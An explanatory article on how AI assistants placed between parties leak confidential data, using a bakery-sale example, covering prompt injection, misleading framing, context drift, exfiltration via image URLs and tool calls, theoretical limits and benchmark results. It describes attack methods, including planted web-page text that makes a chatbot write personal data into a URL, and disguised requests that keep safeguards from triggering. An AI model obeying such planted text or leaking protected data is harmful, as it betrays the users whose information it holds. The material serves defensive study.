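# How language models at a trust boundary are led to leak information: prompt injection, misleading framing and context drift

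## What a language model at a trust boundary does and how it can leak

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies increasingly put such models between parties who do not trust one another equally. A support bot sits between a firm and its customers, and a mail assistant between its owner and the people who write to that owner. A trust boundary is the line between two such parties, or between two sources of data that deserve different degrees of trust. A boundary model is a language model that can read information on one side of that line and communicates with the other. Whoever sets one up relies on it to withhold some of what it can read.

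For example, a woman who wants to sell her bakery might have an assistant of this kind. It reads her mail and files, opens web pages, and answers outsiders by mail and through a chat window on the bakery's website. A note in her files gives the lowest price she would accept, 400,000 euros. The assistant needs this number to turn away hopeless offers for her, but the bidders must not learn it.

### What the model receives

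Before each reply, ordinary software gathers the text the model will work from: instructions, conversation, documents and the results of any tools it has used. This text is called the context. It opens with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the operator (here, the company that runs the assistant). Suppose the owner asks for a reply to the latest bidder. The context might contain the following.

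| Text | Who wrote it | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, among them one to keep the owner's affairs confidential | The operator | developer |
| The request to answer the latest bidder | The owner | user |
| The note with the lowest price | The owner | tool |
| A letter about the bakery's accounts | Her accountant | tool |
| The bidder's mail | A stranger | tool |
| A web page about the bidder's company | Whoever runs the site, and anyone who can post there | tool |
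| Replies and reasoning so far | The model | assistant |

The labels in the last column come from a format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models. Every message gets one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, with tool output last. A program writes each label as a special marker, joins the markers and messages, and converts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. The model receives these numbers as one long sequence.

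*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model receives as "a single continuous stream of tokens", in which role tags mark the divisions. The tags are therefore part of the same stream as the text they label. The model learns to respect them in training, which is a weaker safeguard than those in conventional software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agents (systems in which a model can use tools), points out that programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where data can go in a traditional program, whereas in an agent it can flow from any input to any output.

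In the table, the secret note, the accountant's letter and the stranger's mail are all labelled as tool output, because the label records how a text arrived but not who wrote it. Some systems blur even how a text arrived, as in the typical case that Microsoft (2025) describes, where the software joins the text of a web page to the user's request. Teaching slides from UT Austin accordingly draw the trust boundary at the context, where trusted instructions and untrusted data meet.

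### Three routes to the same leak

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (12 September 2022), though a Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 followed instructions in a text it was supposed to translate. Developers built services on GPT-3 by joining a fixed prompt and a user's text into one string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Database programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately.

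Willison hoped that language models could similarly separate instructions from data, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still takes that view, writing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data.

Some of the earliest prompt injections leaked information. Willison got GPT-3 to print the prompt of a translation service, and people on Twitter got a recruitment startup's bot to repeat its instructions. Both injections were direct because the attackers were talking to the model themselves. In the bakery example, a bidder would type something into the chat window that the model treats as an instruction with more authority than the operator's, and the model would reveal the lowest price in its answer.

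Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can manipulate a model without talking to it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. They demonstrated this against Bing's chatbot and other systems, and classified the ways the text can reach the model: through a page that a search will find, an email to the victim, or a passage that the victim copies and pastes without noticing what is in it. They also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that, like the bakery assistant, read mail, have access to personal data and send mail.

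Here the owner asks for a summary of a bidder's company. The assistant opens the company's page, mistakes a planted passage for part of its instructions, and sends out the price. The owner may not notice, because the planted text can be invisible to a human reader. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against very broad instructions to handle a whole mailbox, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

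The second route is framing, which means presenting a disclosure as routine or authorised so that the model does not recognise it as a disclosure. A bidder's letter might treat the exchange of lowest prices as a customary step in the sale, already agreed with the owner. Such a letter does not have to override the system prompt, because the model can follow its instruction to protect confidential information and still fail to classify the lowest price as confidential. The classification is hard because the same sentence is proper in a letter to the accountant and improper in one to the bidder. The theory of contextual integrity starts from cases like this, and holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting.

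OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker talks people into giving things away. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker, who acts for an employer but deals with strangers, some of whom lie. In one example from 2025, an email falsely presented the transfer of an employee's name and address as an authorised compliance procedure, and the attack worked in half of the trials.

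That mail used both indirect injection and framing, so the two categories overlap. Injection concerns where an instruction comes from and the authority the model gives it, while framing concerns what the disclosure looks like. There is good reason to keep them separate, because an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed.

In context drift, the third route, a model's behaviour moves away from its instructions as the context grows, whether or not anyone is steering it. For example, the assistant might exchange sixty messages with a friendly bidder about the ovens, the lease and the staff, sharing many harmless details, each a little more candid than the last. By then the system prompt is far back in the context, and in the sixty-first message the assistant mentions the lowest price. Nobody planted an instruction or told a lie, and the bidder may not even have been trying to learn the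 price.

### The ways out

A leak channel is any output through which protected information can reach an unauthorised party. The obvious channel is the model's reply, as when the bidder asks a question and the answer contains the price. An operator who monitors only the replies will miss many leaks through other outputs.

A web address can carry information out of a conversation. If a reply contains the address of an image, the program that displays the reply usually fetches the image automatically, and the server receives the full address, including anything the model has written into it. Link previews work in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), data can escape like this even when the visible answer contains nothing sensitive. An ordinary link is slightly safer because somebody has to click on it before the address is sent.

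Tools give the assistant more ways to leak information. Opening a web page sends a request to an outside server, so even reading is a form of outside communication. Microsoft notes that a tool that writes to a public code repository can publish a secret. So can saving a summary in a folder that the bidder's lawyer can open. A message can leak a secret in its text or in the address of an image that loads when the recipient opens the message. Willison (2026) describes this kind of image leak in a Microsoft product, along with download links that need no login, so anyone who has the link can get the file.

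The subtlest leaks occur through indirect signals. Microsoft gives the example of a tool whose use an outsider can observe, so the model can pass on one bit by either calling it or not. Kim and colleagues add the timing and order of tool calls and the pattern of network traffic as possible signals, and knew of no study of such leaks in agents.

The bakery sale gives a simpler example. The assistant politely refuses a bidder who offers 390,000 euros and invites another, who offers 410,000, to visit. It has not told either of them the lowest price, but both have learned something about it from the reply. Confirming a guess also leaks information, as does staying conspicuously silent on one point in an otherwise frank letter. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but eight such answers are enough to identify one value among 256.

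This leak can happen even when the model behaves as it should, because the owner told it to use the price, and using the price reveals something about it. A rule against revealing anything about the price would forbid the task she set, so she has to decide how much the model may reveal and to whom.

Testers can find out which channels are open without harming anyone by planting a canary secret, a made-up fact that should appear nowhere else, in the files and watching for it on the other side of the trust boundary. They usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that reach their goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts does. These two figures can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It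 also matters whether the testers used an adaptive attack, revised against the particular defence being tested, or a fixed list of old attacks that the defence may already have been exposed to.

### Willison's three-part rule

In June 2025, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* gave the rule of thumb that a system is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The untrusted content supplies the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and outside communication gets it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, the attack fails. The bakery assistant has all three, and removing them one at a time shows how useful the rule is.

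Without private data, the assistant cannot read her files or mailbox. It can still tell bidders about the ovens and the opening hours. No instruction, false pretext or long conversation can make it reveal the lowest price she would accept, because it does not have that price. For the same reason, it cannot tell a hopeless offer from a good one.

Without untrusted content, the assistant reads only the owner's files and letters from people she trusts. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's rule, considers a very similar mail assistant and suggests limiting it to trustworthy senders such as close friends. Instructions planted by strangers then never reach the context. The bakery can't use this restriction, because an assistant that answers bidders has to read what they write. It also doesn't stop every leak. The assistant still has private data and a way to communicate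 with outsiders, so after a long enough session it could send the note to the wrong person with no attacker involved. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

That leaves outside communication, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to remove in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*. The assistant now only drafts letters, and the owner sends them. The chat window closes, her mail program loads no outside images, and web browsing has to stop or at least shrink. As a compromise on browsing, OpenAI's agents automatically fetch only addresses that an independent index of the public web has already recorded. OpenAI reasons that such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets.

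When the owner presses "send" on a draft that draws on the secret note, she declassifies information, meaning that she authorises the release of something its label would otherwise hold back. The term comes from information-flow control, in which a system labels data by source and sensitivity and ordinary code controls where the labelled data may go. Her approval is a safeguard only if she checks the draft carefully. Meta warns of users who confirm without checking, and a letter that misleads the model may well mislead her too, especially if she is tired.

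Removing any of the three elements would deprive her of the assistant she wanted, for a reason that applies to boundary models in general. A boundary model reads information on one side and communicates with the other, and whatever the other side writes to it is untrusted content. All three elements are present whenever the information on the near side is private and outsiders can write back, so the rule is more useful for recognising exposure than for removing it.

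Meta tries to make it more usable in two ways. It widens the third property to cover any change of state as well as communication, and it applies the limit to a session, which is a stretch of work that begins with an empty context. An agent may have two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. An agent may also switch which two properties it has partway through a session, by browsing the web first and then permanently giving up outside communication before it opens the private files.

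Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" a system that has all three. He holds that a filter that stops 95% of attacks earns a failing grade in security, because attackers keep trying until they find the rest. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. They can both be right, because a low success rate per attempt protects an owner whom few people attack but does much less for one whose attacker keeps trying. The rule doesn't specify how often attacks succeed, which only experiments can measure.

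### Two neighbouring problems

Two other problems often appear under the same headings. One is the extraction of training data. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can retain passages from the texts it learned from, and an attacker may try to extract them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes both this and the theft of information from the context as privacy compromise. The bakery's lowest price was never in the weights, so the model can't reveal it if the software leaves the note out of the context. Changing the context doesn't remove a passage that is stored in the weights.

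The other is jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into producing content that its developer has tried to rule out, such as help with a crime. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The maxime.sh page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves the definitions from that post, in which jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting the way it combines trusted and untrusted text. NIST likewise treats enabling misuse as a separate aim.

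The techniques overlap, and an attacker can use a jailbreak to get past a system prompt. But jailbreaking is about content that the developer does not want the model to give to anyone. The bakery's lowest price is harmless in itself, and the assistant may share it with the owner and her accountant. A filter for dangerous content would therefore not flag a letter that gives the price to a bidder.

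## Theoretical arguments about why the model cannot reliably guard the boundary

Several researchers argue that nobody can count on getting a model that recognises every trick in a bidder's mail and keeps the lowest price secret, although nothing so far rules one out. They attribute the problem to different causes, each of which would need its own remedy.

### Instructions and data in one stream

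Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but the builders of language models have no equivalent method. Suppose the bakery's website looks up a customer's orders by surname. With a parameterised query, the program sends a command with a gap where the surname belongs, and this command alone determines which operation the database performs. The program sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with stored surnames, even if it looks exactly like a command.

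In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published on 8 December 2025, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data as databases do. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give instructions priority, or scan the input for attacks, but none of these methods changes that mechanism.

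David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. An operator who cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without a language model. David C also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the bakery assistant would lose access to the price as soon as it opened a bidder's mail. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the centre was still urging operators to limit the damage through sandboxing,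 oversight and tight access controls.

This argument does not explain why a model could not learn this distinction, since a model can learn others that nobody built into it, such as the one between French and Spanish. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will ever come.

Ye and colleagues measured what models have learned about roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was in force. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they tagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, the classifier still rated the messages 76% to 88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". The distinction these models had learned therefore depended more on the style of the text, which an attacker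 controls, than on the tag. They tested four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of learning can close the gap completely. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "the" has the same embedding in the operator's instructions and in a stranger's mail. Now suppose that somebody is given one such representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best possible guesser errs with probability

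½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong 1% of the time, and any overlap at all leaves some error. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computations that produce refusals and tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of encoding one message. They conclude that nothing inside this shared pipeline can guarantee that such decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means and never on how somebody has encoded it.

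The overlap is obvious for bare embeddings, but a model's decisions depend on its deeper layers, which combine each token with its surroundings, including role tags. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those layers rather than prove it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible for the models they tested. The conclusion is only that the model offers no guarantee, which is also true of a model that fails once in a billion emails. It does not apply where the design itself enforces the separation, for example where an outside program authorises every tool call.

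*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) builds part of the separation between instructions and data into the model. Software tracks which text arrived as data and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so "the" in a stranger's mail has a different embedding from "the" in the model's instructions. Nothing the stranger writes can undo the rotation. After ordinary training without any examples of attacks, planted instructions succeeded 4.9% of the time on one benchmark, against 14.7% for the same models without the rotation. On a harder benchmark, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. The rotation marks the data in a way an attacker can't remove, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in rotated text, and these fairly small models learned that incompletely.

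*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt gets a score for how badly the model would behave in response, and it counts as safe if the score is below a threshold. Ideally, a filter would leave safe prompts unchanged, make all the others safe, and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways (in mathematical terms, it would be continuous). The paper shows that no filter can do all three. If a series of prompts changes gradually from safe to unsafe, the filter leaves the whole safe stretch unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave unchanged the prompt where that stretch ends, which isn't safe because its score equals the threshold.

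The proof is sound and has been checked by computer, but an operator can easily use defences that the theorem does not cover. The theorem applies only to continuous filters, and a filter that simply rejects some emails is not continuous. The theorem also does not cover training, checks on the output or human review.

A more basic difficulty with separating instructions from data is that the same sentence can be either. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that asks its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that sentence as material to summarise if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user has told it to carry out the document's instructions. Sorting texts by source does not solve this problem, because even a trusted source has limited authority.

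### A claim that the model cannot check

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) therefore treats an injection as a breach of contextual integrity rather than as instructions hidden in data. Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, states its norms in terms of five parameters, one of which is the sender. The paper extends the theory from disclosures to an agent's actions in general, so "sender" here means whoever originated the request.

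One of their examples is an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Nothing in it looks like an attack, and all that matters is whether the department head really approved. The bakery could receive a similar email from a man who says that he is valuing the business for the owner and that she has approved sharing her lowest price with him.

| Parameter | Question | In the valuer's mail |
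|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The valuer, or somebody using his name |
| Receiver | Who will get the information? | Whoever reads the mail at his address |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake? | The owner's |
| Information type | What would the assistant pass on? | The lowest price she would accept |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | Her approval, for which the mail is the only evidence |

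If the valuer is genuine and she did approve, the assistant should send him the price, as it would to her accountant. If she never approved, the same reply is a leak. Cruder injections also rely on false claims. An attacker may imitate a system message, which misrepresents who sent the text, or tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which asserts an authority the attacker does not have.

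Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can falsify whichever parameter the policy relies on, supplying a value that would make the disclosure proper if it were true. The policy can stop the attacker only by rejecting such claims, which would also turn away the genuine valuer. Even if all five parameters are identified correctly, somebody still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. For example, an email might urge the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this is true, but an attacker may have invented it to manipulate the assistant by appealing to the user's interests.

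An appendix to their paper gives a precise version of the core argument. Suppose the owner approved in one state of the world and an attacker made up the approval in another, but the assistant observes exactly the same thing in both, including the results of any checks it can run. It then sends the price with the same probability, p, in both states, so it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p in the first and leaks with probability p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. An assistant that always refuses avoids leaking the price in this way, but it also refuses the real valuer every time.

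The three-line proof requires the model's observations to be the same in both states. Under that condition, it holds for any policy, including one that adapts to the user's request or decides at random. Greater intelligence helps only if the observations contain a clue, such as an address that doesn't match the valuer's firm. The theorem also assumes a norm for what a valuer ought to see, although people may disagree about that norm. It does not establish that such a pair of states exists in any particular system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect these ambiguities to become more common as agents act more independently, but the proof does not show this.

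The argument's main assumption is that true and false cases look alike to the assistant. They no longer do if the assistant can telephone the owner or check a record of approvals that strangers cannot write to. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, a fixed list of permitted actions blocked approved high-impact changes in all 30 runs, but a gate that compared each action with the details of its approval allowed all ten valid actions and blocked all ninety in which some detail did not match.

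A policy can also make better use of evidence it already has, especially the user's request. *ROPE* (2026) compared several policies for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. One rule required every value in an action, such as an address, to come from the user's request, and the agent scored 18.3 for usefulness. Another accepted any value the agent had come across, which raised the score to 35.0 but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. The full system, which adjusts its rules to the user's request, scored 36.7 and let 0.3% succeed. The attacks were fixed, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the rigid rules treated situations the same way even when the user's request showed they were different, and this sacrificed far more usefulness or security than the theorem requires.

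Verification also takes up the owner's time, and if the assistant phones her about every letter, she might as well write the letters herself. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that any one method of checking covers only some claims, while attackers can invent unlimited new contexts. Their conclusion is therefore about fully autonomous agents. An assistant that is allowed to stop and ask can merely delay many of the requests it would otherwise wrongly refuse.

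A human secretary with the same mail and no telephone would be in the same position as the model. OpenAI likens spotting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, much as companies cap the refunds that support staff can give. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reports, OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for scams because people do. The objection is fair when a model obeys a web page because the page is written in the style of a user, since only the developer can fix that. It is weaker in the valuer's case, where no fix to the model can supply the missing fact.

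### A safeguard within the attacker's reach

The valuer's mail at least raises the question of whether he may see the price. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can try to keep that question from coming up.

Shim and colleagues examine a published defence that gives the model strict written rules. When a request for information arrives, the model must check who is asking, seek consent from the person concerned, and wait for an answer from that person's own account. These rules take effect only after the model has classified a message as a request for information, and it bases that classification on a conversation the attacker partly writes. In such a design, they write, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". If the attacker passes the exchange off as ordinary joint work, the model may never start the checks,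 however strict they are.

This route needs no planted instructions, and their threat model excludes prompt injection. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be exposed to this route. An assistant that could phone the owner would be exposed too if it failed to recognise when to call her.

The operator cannot treat the written rules as a guarantee, because every condition in them is a sentence that the model has to interpret. Shim and colleagues support this point with experiments in which models under these rules leaked far more to disguised requests than to open ones. The safeguard does not have to fail, however, since judges also have to rely on what the parties say and still often rule against liars.

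Shim and colleagues' remedy is a form of information-flow control in which ordinary code decides when to run a check. The code intercepts every outgoing message, regardless of how the model has interpreted the conversation. If the recipient is unknown, a separate call to a language model compares the draft with the protected records and returns either "safe" or "blocked". They prove that nothing derived from a protected record gets out unless this call wrongly returns "safe".

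So the guarantee still depends on a model's judgement. The attacker may have influenced the draft that the checker reads, and Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases sometimes get past the checker. But the attacker has fewer ways to cause a leak, because they can no longer prevent the check from running, and the checker answers one narrow question without reading the conversation.

The narrow question also has a drawback for the bakery, because the checker must block anything that reveals or derives from a protected record, even indirectly. Applied strictly, this rule would block the refusal to the bidder who offered 390,000 euros, since the assistant derived the refusal from the lowest price.

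### How often, and at what cost

These arguments show what can go wrong, but none gives a failure rate. Pant and colleagues derive an error that is above zero for even the slightest overlap. Bhatt and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that a region of unsafe prompts survives the rewriting, but the size of that region is not the chance that an attacker's next mail falls inside it. For the valuer's mail, the number of leaks depends on how many such mails are false. If the assistant receives a hundred of them and sends the price each time, it leaks the price once if one comes from an impostor and fifty times if fifty do, although the two error probabilities add up to 1 in both cases.

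The impossibility argument also leaves open how much effort an attack takes. Anyone can guess a password given enough attempts, but passwords are useful because enough attempts usually take too long. A boundary model could be safe in the same sense if an attacker needed years to find a mail that works, or first had to find out which valuer the owner had hired. The theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian allows for limits on the attacker's tools and budget but does not specify them, so it is compatible with both low and high success rates. In their own experiments, ready-made mails claiming prior approval deceived one email assistant in fewer than 1% of cases, while mails that another model kept revising deceived it in 96.7%.

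## Experiments on instructions planted in what the model reads

Researchers test how often planted instructions work in simulated settings, where all secrets are made up and messages go only to simulated mailboxes. Many use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own data, such as emails or account balances, and tools that let an agent read and change it.

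### How a controlled test works

AgentDojo has user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill saved in a file, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The simulated data has placeholders wherever an outsider could plausibly write, like the body of an email, and the software puts the attacker's text there before the run. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the testers can plant the text where the agent will look. They pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The banking setting's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 test cases, and the four settings together have 629.

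During a run, the agent receives the user's request to pay a bill and starts calling tools, one of which returns a result containing the planted text. Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the data to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model as the judge because an injection that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

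The experiments measure useful work separately from attack success. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is measured over the same test cases. An agent that stops at the first odd sentence has a low attack success rate, but the two utility scores show that it does little useful work.

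A low attack success rate can also come from a model's lack of skill. In 2024, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. One injection task told the agent to book an expensive hotel and send an email containing the user's personal details. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a baseline in which testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to find out whether it can achieve the goal at all.

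### A bank assistant and its customer's data

Most of AgentDojo's injection tasks do not involve leaking data. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) say that the tasks that do involve leaks concern data from a source the attacker already controls. They set out to study leaks of any data the agent sees while it works for the user, which is closer to the bakery assistant's situation.

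The experiment used AgentDojo's simulated bank and its 16 user tasks. The planted instructions were to email some of the customer's details to an outsider before finishing the customer's request. One version covered the account balance and address, one covered the password alone, and two covered the password along with one or two other details. Combining these four versions with the 16 tasks gave 64 scenarios for each of six models, all from 2025 or earlier. An attack counted as a success if any of the requested details leaked.

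Attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most of the models, but the rate reached 40% for Llama 4. Under attack, useful work fell by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better.

The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of data requested. When the planted text asked only for the balance and address, it succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of cases and against Llama 4 in 55%. When it asked only for the password, five of the six models never leaked it. Asking for the password and one other detail worked more often, but usually because the model sent only the other detail. For these requests, only GPT-3.5 Turbo (three of sixteen runs, or 18.75%) and Llama 4 (two of sixteen, or 12.5%) leaked the password. When the request included two other details, four of the six models leaked the password at least once.

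Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains this caution, and they found a similar pattern with other highly sensitive data, such as card and passport numbers. The bakery has little reason to rely on this caution, because its lowest acceptable price looks much more like an account balance than a password.

They then tried four defences on GPT-4o. A tool filter makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. A detector, a small separate classifier, scans tool results and halts the run if it finds an attack. The third defence repeats the user's request after every tool call, and the fourth puts delimiters around tool results and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. The researchers also wrote 32 more tasks and repeated the test on all 48. In the table, "useful work" is benign utility.

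| Defence | Useful work, 16 tasks | Attack success, 16 tasks | Useful work, 48 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

The first two columns of results are based on too few leaks to rank the defences reliably. In 64 scenarios, 7.8% is five leaks and 3.1% is two. On the larger set, no defence stopped every leak, and most of the apparent benefit of repeating the request disappeared. The detector still blocked leaks well, but it also cut the agent's useful work by nearly half.

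The tool filter seems to offer good protection with little downside on the 48 tasks, because an agent that only has to look up a balance does not select the email tool and so can't email anyone. The filter does not help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. This is always true for the bakery assistant, because its job is to write to bidders.

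Attacks also worked more often when the user asked for account information or changed login settings than when the user made a payment. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a planted request for data stands out less when the agent is already handling similar data.

### The stages of an injected leak

Several things have to happen before a bidder's web page can extract the lowest price. The planted text has to enter the assistant's context, and the assistant has to treat it as an instruction. The assistant then has to find the price and put it into some output, and this output has to reach the bidder. The chance of a leak along this route is therefore a product:

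P(leak) = P(read) × P(obey, if read) × P(include the secret, if obeyed) × P(deliver, if included)

With made-up values of 90%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the product is 9%. Removing any of the three elements in Willison's rule sets one factor, and therefore the product, to zero. In the banking experiment, the models that emailed the balance but withheld the password had already followed the attacker's instructions. The password was safe only because they refused at the third stage.

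Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, tested such a route on ChatGPT without access to the model's weights, its system prompt or the software around it. In their scenario, the user asks for a summary of a web page that looks harmless in a browser but contains text meant only for the chatbot. This text diverts the chatbot from the summary to a second page, whose contents are meant to keep it from refusing to send personal data. The chatbot then writes a personal detail into a web address and opens that address, which records the detail in the attacker's server log.

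The researchers counted successes only for the injection itself, on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. An older technique succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts, and their own new technique succeeded in 121 of 168 (72%). They demonstrated the complete chain on ChatGPT 5.2 with a made-up birthday, which appeared in the server log five seconds after the chatbot opened the first page.

That demonstration shows that information could be leaked this way in a live product. Yang and colleagues don't give a success rate for the whole chain or report at which stage the failed attempts stopped, so it is unclear how often the attack works. The 72% doesn't measure this, since a chatbot that has obeyed may still refuse to send the birthday. That figure also depended on the attacker guessing the user's request in advance, and small differences in tone affected the outcome. All the prompts were in Korean.

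*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) provides better evidence about where injection attempts stop. In one of its scenarios, a first agent reads a poisoned web page and saves a summary, and a second agent reads the summary and sends a report. Each planted text contained a unique marker, and software logged how far the marker travelled.

Every model tested read the planted text. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the marker appeared in the summary and reached an outgoing message in all eight runs of each model. With GPT-5-mini, it appeared in the summary in 3 of 20 runs and reached an outgoing message in all three. It never appeared in a summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 40 runs across the two models. When the summary omitted the marker, a tester who looked only at the final message would have credited the second agent with resisting an attack that had not reached it.

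The marker was part of the attacker's text, so this experiment tracked whether the planted instruction was passed on, not whether a secret leaked. A summary that kept the instruction but dropped the marker would also have counted as stopping it, although Wang describes the summaries as clean. The samples are small, and the planted texts were not disguised.

Wang also found that the same stage of an attack can be blocked on one route and succeed on another. DeepSeek Chat carried out planted instructions in none of the 24 runs in which they were in its stored memory, but in all eight runs in which they arrived in a tool result. Blocking a stage prevents every leak that has to pass through it, but an attacker with a choice of routes will look for one that avoids that stage.

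### Measurements on newer models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 tasks, such as fixing software or sorting files. Of its 56 attacks, 11 aim to steal data such as passwords and access keys, and the rest aim at sabotage or extra privileges. On average, 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4.

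The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is an artefact of a spending limit that cut many of its runs short, since an agent that has been stopped can't carry out the attacker's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness. Every model explicitly refused in 1% of runs or fewer, so most of the failed attacks failed for some other reason.

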